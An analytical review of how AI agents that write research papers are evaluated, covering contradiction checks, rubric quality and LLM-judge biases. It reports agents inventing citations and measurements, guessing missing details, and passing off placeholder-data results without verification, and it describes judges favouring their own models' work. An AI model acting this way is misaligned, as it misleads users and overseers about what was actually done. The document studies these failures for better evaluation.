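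The count also depends on how the check divides the text. PINO builds a group by adding people one at a time, each interacting with a "pivot" person. In the source, the pivot can be anyone already in the group, but Claude Code always used person 1. The check flagged this misunderstanding in two places, so it accounts for two of Claude Code's 13 major contradictions.

### Citations

Miyai and colleagues score citations by comparing citation keys, the short codes that LaTeX uses to link a citation to a bibliography entry. Precision is the share of the generated paper's citations that also appear in the source, and recall is the share of the source's citations that appear in the generated paper. They count a citation as invented if its key isn't in the bibliography file.

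| Agent | Invented citations per paper | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Claude Code (multi-agent), Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Invented citations were a serious problem only for Sonnet 4, and some of those may have been mistyped keys for real papers. Codex's precision is below 1 even though it invented no citations, presumably because the bibliography files contain entries that the source papers never cite.

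A sentence can be false even when its citation key is correct. Codex's version of PINO cites FreeMotion, an earlier motion generator, and wrongly groups it with systems that model several people jointly. According to the source paper, FreeMotion generates people one at a time. The citation score counts the citation as a success, while the contradiction check counts the false claim as a major error.

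### How reliable the totals are

To validate the check, Miyai and colleagues manually examined 97 claims it had labeled major contradictions in papers by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 96% were genuine contradictions or fabrications. With a sample this size, the true rate is probably between 90% and 98%. They were judging their own method and knew the check had flagged every claim, but comparing a number with its source leaves little room for bias.

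This shows that the check rarely raises false alarms. Miyai and colleagues didn't measure how many errors it misses, because finding every error in a paper by hand would take too much work. They argue that precision alone is enough to compare models, which is true only if the check misses errors at similar rates for each model.

The main comparison would change only if the check caught a much larger share of one system's errors than of the other's. If the check catches 80% of Claude Code's errors, the true total with Sonnet 4.6 is about 13 per paper. Codex with GPT-5.4 would have as many only if the check caught 23% of its errors. But the other four configurations are all between 9.8 and 12.0 errors per paper, so a modest difference in missed errors could easily change their order.

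Miyai and colleagues' check may miss some errors, because a language model can misjudge a claim even when it has the right paper. *ScholarStack* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a system that turns papers into reusable notes for research agents. In one test, a language model had to decide whether a paper supported a claim, supported only a weaker version, merely covered the same topic or was irrelevant. It labeled 37 of 80 claims correctly from the article text and 41 from the notes, when guessing would get about 20. This result doesn't give an error rate for Miyai and colleagues' check, because overstatements are harder to judge than wrong numbers and GPT-5.4 may be better at this.

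An evaluator could estimate how many errors the check misses by planting some, as Dycke and Gurevych did to test AI reviewers. The evaluator would change 20 facts in an accurate text, run the check and count how many of the changes it finds.

### Inventions that pass as neutral

The neutral label keeps ordinary background and true details from receiving the code, but it also covers invented details about the study itself that the source doesn't contradict.

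Claude Code's version of PINO may contain a made-up measurement that the check missed. Its "Runtime Analysis" reports that generating two people's movements takes about 90 seconds on an A100, a high-end Nvidia chip, compared with under 5 seconds for the system PINO builds on. None of the seven tables in the reconstruction contains timings, and none of the 13 marked errors concerns them. If the source has no timings either, the agent made these up.

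An error total that leaves out unsupported claims can make one system look much better than another when they differ mainly in the kind of problem. The *ScholarStack* team counted unverifiable claims separately when checking AI-written related-work sections for 64 papers. When the writing agent worked from full papers, 1.81% of its claims were false, 2.14% had the wrong citation and 4.23% were unverifiable. When it worked from the team's notes instead, the figures were 1.15%, 1.10% and 5.31%. The notes reduced false claims and wrong citations from a combined 3.95% to 2.25%, but the totals including unverifiable claims were much closer, at 8.18% and 7.57%.

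Some systems are much stricter. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research agent that records every value its experiments produce. After the agent writes a paper, software compares each number in the text with the record. The software rejects the whole paper if it finds an unmatched number in the Abstract, Results or Experiments, and it replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder. This suits a system that has a complete record of its own experiments, but it would be too harsh for reconstruction because a source paper doesn't contain every true fact about a study.

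For reconstruction, it would be better to split the neutral label into general background and claims about the study. Background such as "Engineers often inspect bridges by eye" needs no support from the source paper, but "three engineers labeled the photographs" does. Neutral claims about the study wouldn't have to count as false, because reporting how many there are would be enough to show whether an agent with few contradictions was inventing details that the source doesn't contradict.

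### Missing information and guessing

An agent can contradict the source by misreading its materials or by guessing at something missing from them. Miyai and colleagues' 12-paper trial helps separate these causes because its longer overviews (about 1,492 words instead of 463) had more detail on the method and experiments.

| Model (in Claude Code) | Overview | Coverage | Major contradictions per paper |
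|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | usual | 3.49 | 8.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | longer | 3.64 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | usual | 3.83 | 9.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | longer | 4.17 | 2.3 |

With the longer overview, Sonnet 4.6 made 77% fewer major contradictions. Its average fell to 2.3, which is lower than the 3.0 for Codex with GPT-5.4 on the full benchmark with short overviews, although the sets of papers differ. Most of Sonnet 4.6's errors in the standard test therefore seem to come from details that the short overview leaves out. Sonnet 4's errors fell by only a third, so the older model also made many mistakes about information it had been given.

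For example, the short overview of EgoLife, the dataset paper, mentions that the system retrieves the "top-k" pieces of evidence for each question. The longer overview adds that the main experiments used the top three clips, each 30 seconds long. A writer who has only the short overview must find those numbers in the code or tables, leave them out, or guess.

*CiteBench* (2022), an older test of writing citation passages, has the same problem. In one example, the original passage compares the shape of German parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure) with that of others, but the supplied abstracts don't cover the shape of German trees. The researchers concede that it is "not reasonable to expect a model" to produce such a passage. Three annotators rated 150 outputs on five-point scales, with averages of 3.73 for readability but only 2.04 for consistency with the original. The models and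 the test both contributed to the low consistency score. As Zhang and colleagues point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, nobody has measured how many of the original passages contain information missing from the abstracts.

The problem is less serious for contradictions than for coverage, because an agent that doesn't know a detail can leave it out, which lowers coverage but adds no contradiction. Codex with GPT-5.4 worked from the same short overviews as Claude Code and made less than a third as many contradictions. The standard test therefore largely measures what an agent does when it doesn't know a detail. This is worth measuring because real authors' notes also have gaps, and short notes don't justify inventing a learning rate. But the total of 10.4 combines this with a different ability, reporting known facts accurately.

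The test also encourages guessing. The writing prompt requires a "complete" and "scientifically accurate" paper of a set length, and a later prompt has the agent lengthen a text that is too short. Neither includes instructions for handling missing details. A human author would leave a gap and ask a colleague, but here a gap may lower the coverage score. Miyai and colleagues could let the agent mark missing details with a placeholder, as *AutoResearchClaw* does. If contradictions then fell sharply, that would show that many of the original ones came from pressure to write a complete paper of the set length.

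Some errors may come from a reasonable reading of the materials. Codex made the same mistake as Claude Code about PINO's pivot. Both reconstructions include a table with the same caption, which describes groups built "using 1 as a pivot". The caption probably came with the supplied table, and both agents seem to have mistaken one experiment's setup for a general rule. When different agents make the same error, the evaluator should check the materials before attributing it to the writing.

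### Checking the paper against code and data

A paper's text can also mislead a grader about what its authors did. *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for research agents, includes tasks in which an agent carries out a small study and submits a report, its code and other files such as datasets. Each task has a rubric of required steps, such as using the right dataset. An LLM judge assesses each criterion three times, once from the report, once from the code and once from the other files, and each time marks it as met, failed or impossible to judge. A criterion counts as met only if the judge marks it as met at least once and never as failed.

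In 44% of assessments, the report appeared to satisfy the criterion and nothing contradicted it. In another 16%, the report appeared to satisfy it but the code or other files showed otherwise. A grader who read only the reports would therefore have been wrong about more than a quarter of the criteria that seemed to be met. In 3% of assessments, checking the other files helped the agent, because they showed work that the report didn't mention. A person who spot-checked 50 of the judge's scores agreed with 92% of them. The judge's mistakes included giving credit for vague mentions and for code that missed an important subtlety.

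Zhang and colleagues report that in eight of ten tasks from MLR-Bench, another test of research agents, Claude Code produced results based on synthetic or placeholder data without verifying them.

Newer audits look for these problems directly. *ScientistOne* (2026) reruns the submitted solution to see whether it gets the reported score, and uses a language model to compare the method section with the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which first reads a paper's code for mismatches, such as a named dataset that the program replaces with synthetic data, and then runs it.

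A number can appear in the files and still not support the claim it is used for. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number exists would accept almost all of them. The paper also tested a stricter checker that traces each number to the result it is supposed to describe. The claims this checker certified were nearly always sound, but most of those it couldn't certify were also traceable, so a failed check is weak evidence of an error.

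Running the code also has limits. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a tool's result applies to whatever the tool ran, which may not match the claim in the paper. For example, a script can correctly report 91% accuracy on half the photographs while the paper claims 91% on all of them.

In reconstruction, the human authors have already run the experiments, so the writing agent can only misdescribe them. Miyai and colleagues' second stage has the code and tables needed to detect this, but it only receives claims that conflict with the paper's text. Suppose the bridge paper omits the number of training rounds, the code has 20 and the reconstruction has 50. The first stage should label the claim neutral, so it never reaches the second stage. Sending neutral claims about the study to the second stage would allow them to be checked against the code, but the run would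 take longer.

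## Whether the rubric itself is sound

A low coverage score can come from a bad paper, a careless judge or a faulty rubric. Suppose the source paper on cracks in bridges reports 6,000 training photographs but the rubric lists 5,000. A reconstruction with the right number loses marks, and a more careful judge makes that loss more certain. If the rubric has the right number but the judge misreads the reconstruction, a better judge would solve the problem.

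An evaluator can look for both kinds of error by scoring the source paper against its own rubric. Every element should get a 5. When one doesn't, a person can compare it with the source passage to see whether the rubric or the judge's score contains the error. This check can't reveal missing elements, because the source paper can get a 5 on every listed element even when the list is incomplete.

A rubric's requirements can affect grades far more than the choice of judge model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), LLM judges applied several rubrics to 24 correct and 48 flawed reports on planted scenarios. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to about 96% depending on the rubric, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. Some model-written rubric drafts apparently required advice on fixing the problems. The model learned that this advice was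 optional when it revised the drafts after seeing 36 labeled reports. Coverage scores probably wouldn't vary this much, because averages are less sensitive than pass rates, where one unreasonable requirement can fail a good report.

### How a rubric can fail

Here are the main flaws, with examples from the bridge paper.

| Flaw | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing element | Nothing about missed cracks in wet concrete | A text can omit the main weakness at no cost |
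| Invented element | "The section reports tests in tunnels" | Every faithful text loses marks |
| Redundant elements | Two elements about the 91% result | One fact counts twice |
| Wrong importance label | Camera model labeled "high" | A weighted score rewards trivia |
| Trivial element | "The section describes an experiment" | Every text gains marks |

Trivial elements also shrink the measured differences between agents. If every agent gets a 5 on four of 14 elements, an average gap of 0.7 points on the other ten becomes 0.5 across all 14.

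One can test each rubric by using it to grade a reconstruction of another paper from the same field, then rewrite any element on which that reconstruction scores well. This is better than deleting every element on which all agents do well, because some of those elements, such as EgoLife's six volunteers, are essential.

Experts' rubrics may have flaws as well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five specialists and vote on which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the experts tended to give heavier weights to criteria the panel considered less essential. This shows that the model and the human experts disagreed, but the experts may sometimes have been right.

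In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined rubrics that physicians had written for 525 medical conversations. In 89% of the conversations, a majority of five LLM judges found that the rubric left out something the conversation called for. That figure should be treated with caution because the judges disagreed widely about flaws in general. For example, their estimates of how many rubrics contained uninformative criteria ranged from 12% to 90%.

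Their regrading experiment is firmer evidence. Some criteria gave full points for meeting "at least one of" several requirements, and others required all of them. Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds into separate items, divided the points equally among the items and regraded the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, while splitting the "all" criteria raised them. The ranking of six models did not change.

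Asking a language model whether a rubric is sound is a poor safeguard. When Aich and colleagues planted known flaws in rubrics, Claude Opus 4.8 named the right flaw, or correctly reported none, only 57% of the time. It correctly reported no flaw for just 18% of the rubrics without a planted one.

### Counting missed, invented and redundant elements

When an expert rubric exists, an evaluator can measure a model's draft against it. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, score the similarity of each pair of elements from 0 to 1, choose a threshold and calculate three rates:

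- missed = expert elements with no sufficiently similar model element ÷ all expert elements
- invented = model elements with no sufficiently similar expert element ÷ all model elements
- redundant = pairs of model elements that are too similar ÷ all pairs of model elements

Suppose an expert writes three elements for the bridge paper and a model writes four, with these similarities:

| Model's element | Expert: photographs used | Expert: comparison with older detector | Expert: wet concrete |
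|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training and test sets | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Program found 91% of cracks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Program beat the older detector | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plans to use drones | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model has missed one of the three expert elements (wet concrete), or 33%, and invented one of its own four (drones), or 25%. If its two elements about accuracy have a similarity of 0.6 and no other pair exceeds 0.5, one of the six pairs is redundant, or 17%.

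The drone element might still be good. It counts as invented because the expert didn't list it, even if the source paper discusses drones at length. When the task is to reconstruct a paper, the source paper is a better standard than the expert's list. Software could check that the quotations attached to PaperWrite-Bench's elements appear in the source paper, and a person could check that they support the elements.

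Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, write rubrics with and without examples. Their method, RubricRAG, finds similar questions and shows the model the human-written rubrics for them. At a threshold of 0.2, this reduced missed elements from 56% to 41% and invented elements from 56% to 42%, but redundant pairs rose from 13% to 17%. In one redundant pair, from a rubric for a question about labor at a rural clinic, one criterion rewarded advice to transfer the patient and the other penalized its absence.

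These rates are useful for comparing two methods but mean little by themselves, because they depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.1 cuts the invented share when retrieval isn't used from 56% to 9%.

### Similar scores from different rubrics

*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of model-written rubrics. It covers rubrics for reproducing a paper's experiments, as in PaperBench. Hong and colleagues converted rubrics to checklists, had two models write their own in four settings, and compared the results with the reference rubrics in two ways.

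In one comparison, Hong and colleagues matched the generated criteria against the reference criteria. According to Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, software turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two criteria match if their embeddings' cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, exceeds 0.7. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match a reference criterion, and recall is the share of reference criteria that match a generated one. Hong and colleagues also used ROUGE to measure shared wording.

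The researchers also compared the scores from the two rubrics. For each paper, about five code repositories were graded with both rubrics, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, then averaged it over papers. With five repositories, swapping two adjacent repositories in the ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9, so the result for any single paper is rough.

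Giving the models more than the basic prompt substantially improved score alignment, and the best settings came close to the human baseline. Similarity improved only modestly. The generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, tended to produce high scores and were less well adapted to a paper's field.

Two rubrics can produce similar scores without having similar criteria, because work that is good in one way tends to be good in others. If the expert rubric checks the training settings and the generated one checks the data preparation, they may still rank five repositories identically. Correlation also doesn't measure whether one rubric is more generous than the other. If an expert rubric gives the repositories 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points, and a generated one gives them 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, the correlation is perfect even though the averages are 40 and 80.

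A similarity measure would probably match two criteria that differ only in the learning rate, 0.003 in one and 0.01 in the other, even though one is wrong. Scores also depend heavily on how a match is defined. When Skalnes and colleagues used a language model to match criteria, the F1 score was around 0.5 under a loose definition and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to imply the other.

In Dhole and Agichtein's results on 300 health questions, similarity and score alignment sometimes moved in opposite directions:

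| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Similarity rated by a model | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random example rubrics | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Fine-tuning on human rubrics | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| RubricRAG (without reasoning) | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Reinforcement learning produced rubrics slightly more similar to the human ones than random examples did, but the scores agreed much less. Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to imitate the wording of the human rubrics.

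Skalnes and colleagues therefore propose a more direct test. A model edits an answer until it meets every criterion in one rubric, and they check whether its score on the other rubric rises. They tried this on 105 health questions, comparing rubrics from three models with expert rubrics. Answers edited to meet all of Opus 5's criteria also met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. The other two models' rubrics produced no significant gain. Editing the answers to fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect, making them fail 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

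Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are better at detecting a decline than at guiding improvement. Answer length may explain part of the difference. The edits that made answers fail the generated rubrics also shortened the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting more than half of an answer will lower its score under almost any rubric.

Reconstruction rubrics should do better on this test because GPT-5.4 reads the source paper before drafting them, whereas the health rubrics came from the question alone. An evaluator could check this by revising a few reconstructed sections to satisfy every machine-drafted element, then scoring them on a rubric that a specialist wrote separately.

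### When another model writes the rubric

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models agree on what to grade. Its framework, GER-Eval, has a model write criteria for a task and then score texts with them. The study used five models from the GPT-4o generation and four datasets covering conversation, instruction following and summaries of news and biomedical papers.

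The models wrote sensible criteria, usually five to eight per dataset. Siro and colleagues found their scoring consistent within each model but inconsistent across models. But when a model applied its own criteria with and without worked examples, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.8 in only eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset. None of those eight involved the biomedical summaries, which are the closest of the four datasets to research papers.

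GER-Eval's criteria are general qualities such as coherence, so the models had more room to differ than they would when extracting facts from a paper. Still, the result is a reason not to treat consistency as proof of a good rubric. GPT-5.4 both drafts and applies the rubrics in PaperWrite-Bench, so it could overlook the same kind of point at both stages. Having another company's model draft rubrics for a few papers would show how much the rubrics depend on the model that drafts them.

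A bad enough rubric is worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that rubrics generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. It also cites *RubricBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,147 difficult pairs of answers and on which replacing the models' rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average. The models' rubrics mostly covered surface features such as format and length, and missed requirements that the question only implied. Giving the models more computing time did not close the gap.

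This is more a warning about careless rubrics than a case against reconstruction. A model that has the source paper must pick out the paper's important points, which is easier than working out from a question what a good answer would contain. Miyai and colleagues could also tell papers apart better with a rubric than without one, though that doesn't prove the rubric ranks them correctly.

### One good paper among many

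A rubric can describe its source paper perfectly and still be unfair, because the published version is only one of many good ways to report the study. Another competent author might discuss different earlier work, explain the method through an example or give less space to a secondary experiment. A grader using a rubric made from the published text would count some of these choices as omissions.

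The clearest evidence comes from *ArxivDIGESTables* (Newman and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can build tables comparing several papers. It measures how many columns of a human-made table the model recovers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the generated columns that were absent from the human table were not significantly less useful than the others, yet a score based only on recovery would give the model no credit for them. These columns may still be less useful, since a small study can miss a real difference, but the result shows that recovery and usefulness need separate measurements.

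Miyai and colleagues partly address this by fixing the section headings and reviewing the elements by hand. The fixed headings keep the agent from losing marks for dividing the paper differently, but it still chooses what goes into each section. The review is a weaker protection. It let through the EgoLife element that specifies how the Introduction should open, perhaps because someone checking a list against the source paper is more likely to ask whether each item is true than whether a good paper could omit it.

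The published scores allow a rough test of how much this matters. Authors have the most freedom in Related Work, which is also where every agent scored lowest. Averaging only the other five sections raises the overall scores by 0.14 to 0.21 points (from 3.86 to 4.00 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) and doesn't change the order of the five configurations. Legitimate differences in the choice of earlier work may therefore lower the scores somewhat, but they don't explain the ranking.

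The objection is weaker for Method and Experiment, where most elements should be facts that any faithful account must include. Some of the lost coverage also comes from gaps in the short overviews rather than differences of taste.

Earlier versions of the source papers could provide a better test, because many authors revise a manuscript between submission and publication without changing the research. If the submitted version scored 4.5 on the rubric made from the published version, the missing half point would mostly reflect the authors' choices about presentation. A reconstruction that also scored 4.5 would then be about as close to the published paper as the submitted version was.

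### What correcting a draft can achieve

Writing rubrics for 51 papers would take years of work at PaperBench's rate of several weeks per rubric. Correcting machine drafts takes far less time. PaperWrite-Bench has roughly 3,500 elements, going by its section averages. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check them all in about 120 hours, which PaperBench could easily have spent on a single paper.

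The time saving is greatest for errors visible in the list. A reviewer can quickly correct a wrong number, delete an invented element or merge two that overlap. Finding a missing element is much slower because the reviewer has to read the whole section and decide what matters without help from the list.

Approval from reviewers is weak evidence that a rubric is sound. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business cases with rubrics they had written themselves, then rated a machine-made rubric as acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. Yet their scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the automated scores, though some of that disagreement may come from the judge rather than the rubric.

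A record of the corrections would be more informative. *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for paper reproduction, reports how many claims its review deleted, modified, added and merged for individual papers, along with the main problem. Similar figures for PaperWrite-Bench would show whether GPT-5.4's drafts needed light editing or substantial repair. Very few additions could mean that the drafts were complete, or that the reviewers mostly checked what was already there.

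To tell these apart, reviewers could list a section's essential points before they see the draft. The source paper's authors are best placed to do this, much as *Into the Unknown* has scientists set the conditions that its rubrics check. They wouldn't need to write a full rubric. If authors from ten papers each spent an hour listing what a faithful account must include, Miyai and colleagues could estimate how often the drafts miss something important, which they can't learn by checking the existing elements.

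## Biases and inconsistency in LLM judges

A sound rubric still produces misleading scores if the judge applies it inconsistently. Some inconsistency is random, as when a judge gives the same section a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Bias pushes scores in the same direction every time.

- score given = deserved score + bias + random error

Averaging independent runs divides the typical random error by the square root of the number of runs, but it doesn't reduce the bias. If a judge scores papers 0.3 points too high on average and its random error is typically 0.6 points, averaging four runs reduces the random error to 0.3 points. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.06, but the average score is still about 0.3 points too high.

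Each agent's overall score in PaperWrite-Bench combines roughly 3,500 element scores, so random errors largely average out. Independent random errors of 0.6 per element would shift the overall score by only about 0.01. The errors aren't fully independent, because the judge scores a whole section in one call, but random variation still has little effect on the overall scores. It matters more for a single section, where 14 elements would leave an error of about 0.16. Bias can distort both section scores and overall scores.

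### The order of options and elements

Choosing a score from a list of described levels is a multiple-choice question, and language models tend to favour certain positions in a list whatever the options are. If the order never changes, nobody can tell this habit from a real judgment. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two by having six open models score the same texts with five levels in ten different orders. Each level appeared twice in each position, so a judge without the habit would pick each position about 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, four of the judges chose the first and last positions this often:

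| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction varies by model, so no single order is safe for every judge. When Xu and colleagues compared one fixed order with the average over ten orders, the winner among four candidate texts changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may only be broken ties, because a fixed order mostly produces whole-number scores, which tie more often than the fractional scores produced by averaging.

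Rewording the prompt helped little. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by about 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

Changing the order worked best. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the gain in agreement with human ratings that ten balanced orders gave, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%. The judges ran at a setting that makes replies nearly identical, so the repeats had little random error to remove. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Shuffling turns a positional bias into random variation, which averaging can reduce.

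For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger on scales with two or nine, so a yes-or-no scale doesn't avoid it. This slightly favours the five-level scale in PaperWrite-Bench.

The order of the criteria also matters. When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80.

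Miyai and colleagues' grading could have both problems, because their prompt always lists the levels from 5 down to 1 and the judge scores all of a section's elements in one call. Xu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4, so the size of the effect is unknown. If every agent's section is graded with the elements in the same order, a constant shift cancels out when agents are compared, but it still raises or lowers each score.

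The software could shuffle the levels and elements for each section of each source paper, then use the same order for all five agents. Comparisons between agents would stay fair, and averaging over 51 papers would remove most of the positional effect without extra calls.

### The direction of the scale

A model's training data contains many uses of "5 out of 5" as praise, so the model might give a good text a high number even when the rubric defines 5 as very poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges by reversing the scale so that 1 was the best score. They subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back, then checked how often they matched the scores from the normal scale.

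A mismatch could also be random, so the researchers ran the normal prompt twice as a baseline. These are three of the results for news summaries:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |

Gemma is very consistent until the scale changes, whereas GPT-5.4 changes 14% of its scores even when the prompt stays the same. Without this same-prompt baseline, the two models would look equally affected by the scale change.

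GPT-5.4 is the judge in PaperWrite-Bench. Reversing the scale lowered its exact agreement by at most about 4 points beyond its ordinary variation across the four tests with five-point scales. On the only ten-point scale, the drop was 15.5 points. Its weakest criterion for summaries was consistency with the source article, where agreement dropped 8.7 points. This is a little worrying because grading a reconstructed paper requires a similar check against a source. However, exact agreement only measures how many scores changed, not whether the average rose or fell.

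To correct for this bias, Kim and colleagues averaged one normal score and one reversed score. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging any two runs reduces random error. In a fairer test, they compared the mixed pair with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, using four open judges on five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. Reversing the scale is a good way to detect this bias, but there is little evidence that averaging the two directions cancels it. The bias would cancel only if the two directions had equal and opposite errors.

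### Leniency

Training a model to be helpful and agreeable may also make it a generous grader. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) tested this by having four open models answer 348 research questions across 33 fields and another 73 in biomedicine, using the abstracts of relevant papers. The researchers then made damaged versions of the answers and had the same four models grade both the original and damaged answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

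The damage was either subtle or extreme. For correctness, the subtle version added a sentence from an answer on a related topic, and the extreme version added unrelated sports news. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, still scored the answers with sports news above 4 for correctness.

The expected score in these cases was 1, which seems too harsh. The criterion is whether the answer correctly represents the abstracts, and one sentence about basketball doesn't make the rest of the answer wrong. A judge could reasonably deduct most of the marks for relevance instead. The study is better evidence that a weak judge can overlook obvious damage than of how generous that judge is.

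D'Souza and colleagues also retrained the small judge. Training it to imitate ordinary ratings made it even more lenient, and training it only on damaged answers made it too severe. A mixture of good and damaged answers worked best. With that training, the judge gave high scores to the original answers, around 3 to subtly damaged ones and around 1 to extremely damaged ones. Those were roughly the scores it was rewarded for giving during training, and the test used the same kinds of damage, so the judge may have learned to spot only those kinds.

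Current LLM judges are sometimes harsher than human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with cheaper classifiers and found that the LLM judges gave lower scores on average than human raters on six of seven sets of graded texts. On essays by language learners, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, but no LLM judge put more than 4.2% of its scores there. The human labels rounded half levels up, which widens the gap. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a judge is lenient or harsh, and by how much.

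Repeating the grading wouldn't correct for leniency, because a lenient judge would inflate the scores each time. If GPT-5.4 inflated every agent's scores equally, the ranking would stay the same, but the best coverage score, 72% of the available range, would be too high. To test for leniency, an evaluator could delete the passages that support ten rubric elements from a source paper and have GPT-5.4 score what remains. All ten elements should drop to 1, unless the paper makes the same points elsewhere in the section.

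*Rulers* (2026) tries to prevent undeserved credit by making the judge support its scores with quotations from the graded text, which software then checks against that text. The system also fixes the rubric in advance and, after grading, adjusts the scores to fit the way human graders use the scale.

Requiring the judge to quote evidence would suit reconstruction well. The PaperWrite-Bench judge briefly explains each score but doesn't have to quote anything. If it had to quote the sentence behind every score above 1, it couldn't give credit for a comparison with an older detector that the text never mentions. But a quotation shows only that the words are in the text. The judge could still quote "The program did better than the older detector" and generously give it a 5. It could also miss a relevant passage and wrongly score the element 1, leaving no quotation to check.

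### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may also be lenient towards some writers and not others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for this with criteria that software can check, so that differences of taste couldn't explain the results. Twelve models produced texts and programs, then judged their own work and each other's. The criteria came from writing instructions, such as "no commas", and from tests that a program had to pass.

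The measure uses only criteria that the work really failed:

- self-preference ratio = rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own failures ÷ rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures

One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A family ratio replaces the judge's own failures with those of other models from its family.

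| Judge | Own work, writing instructions | Own work, code tests | Family's work, code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

On the writing instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not one of them, because its margin of error runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which includes 1.

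GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code compares two error rates that may both be low, since GPT-5 was right about 97% of the code criteria overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot than a weak one's, which would raise the ratio even without favouritism. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing work of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two groups that the judges found hardest, so difficulty explains only part of the ratio.

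Models may prefer their own work because they recognise it. When the nine open judges had to guess whether they had written a program, their combined ratio was 1.88 for work they recognised and 0.72 for work they didn't. More reasoning did not reduce the preference. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate on the writing instructions, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

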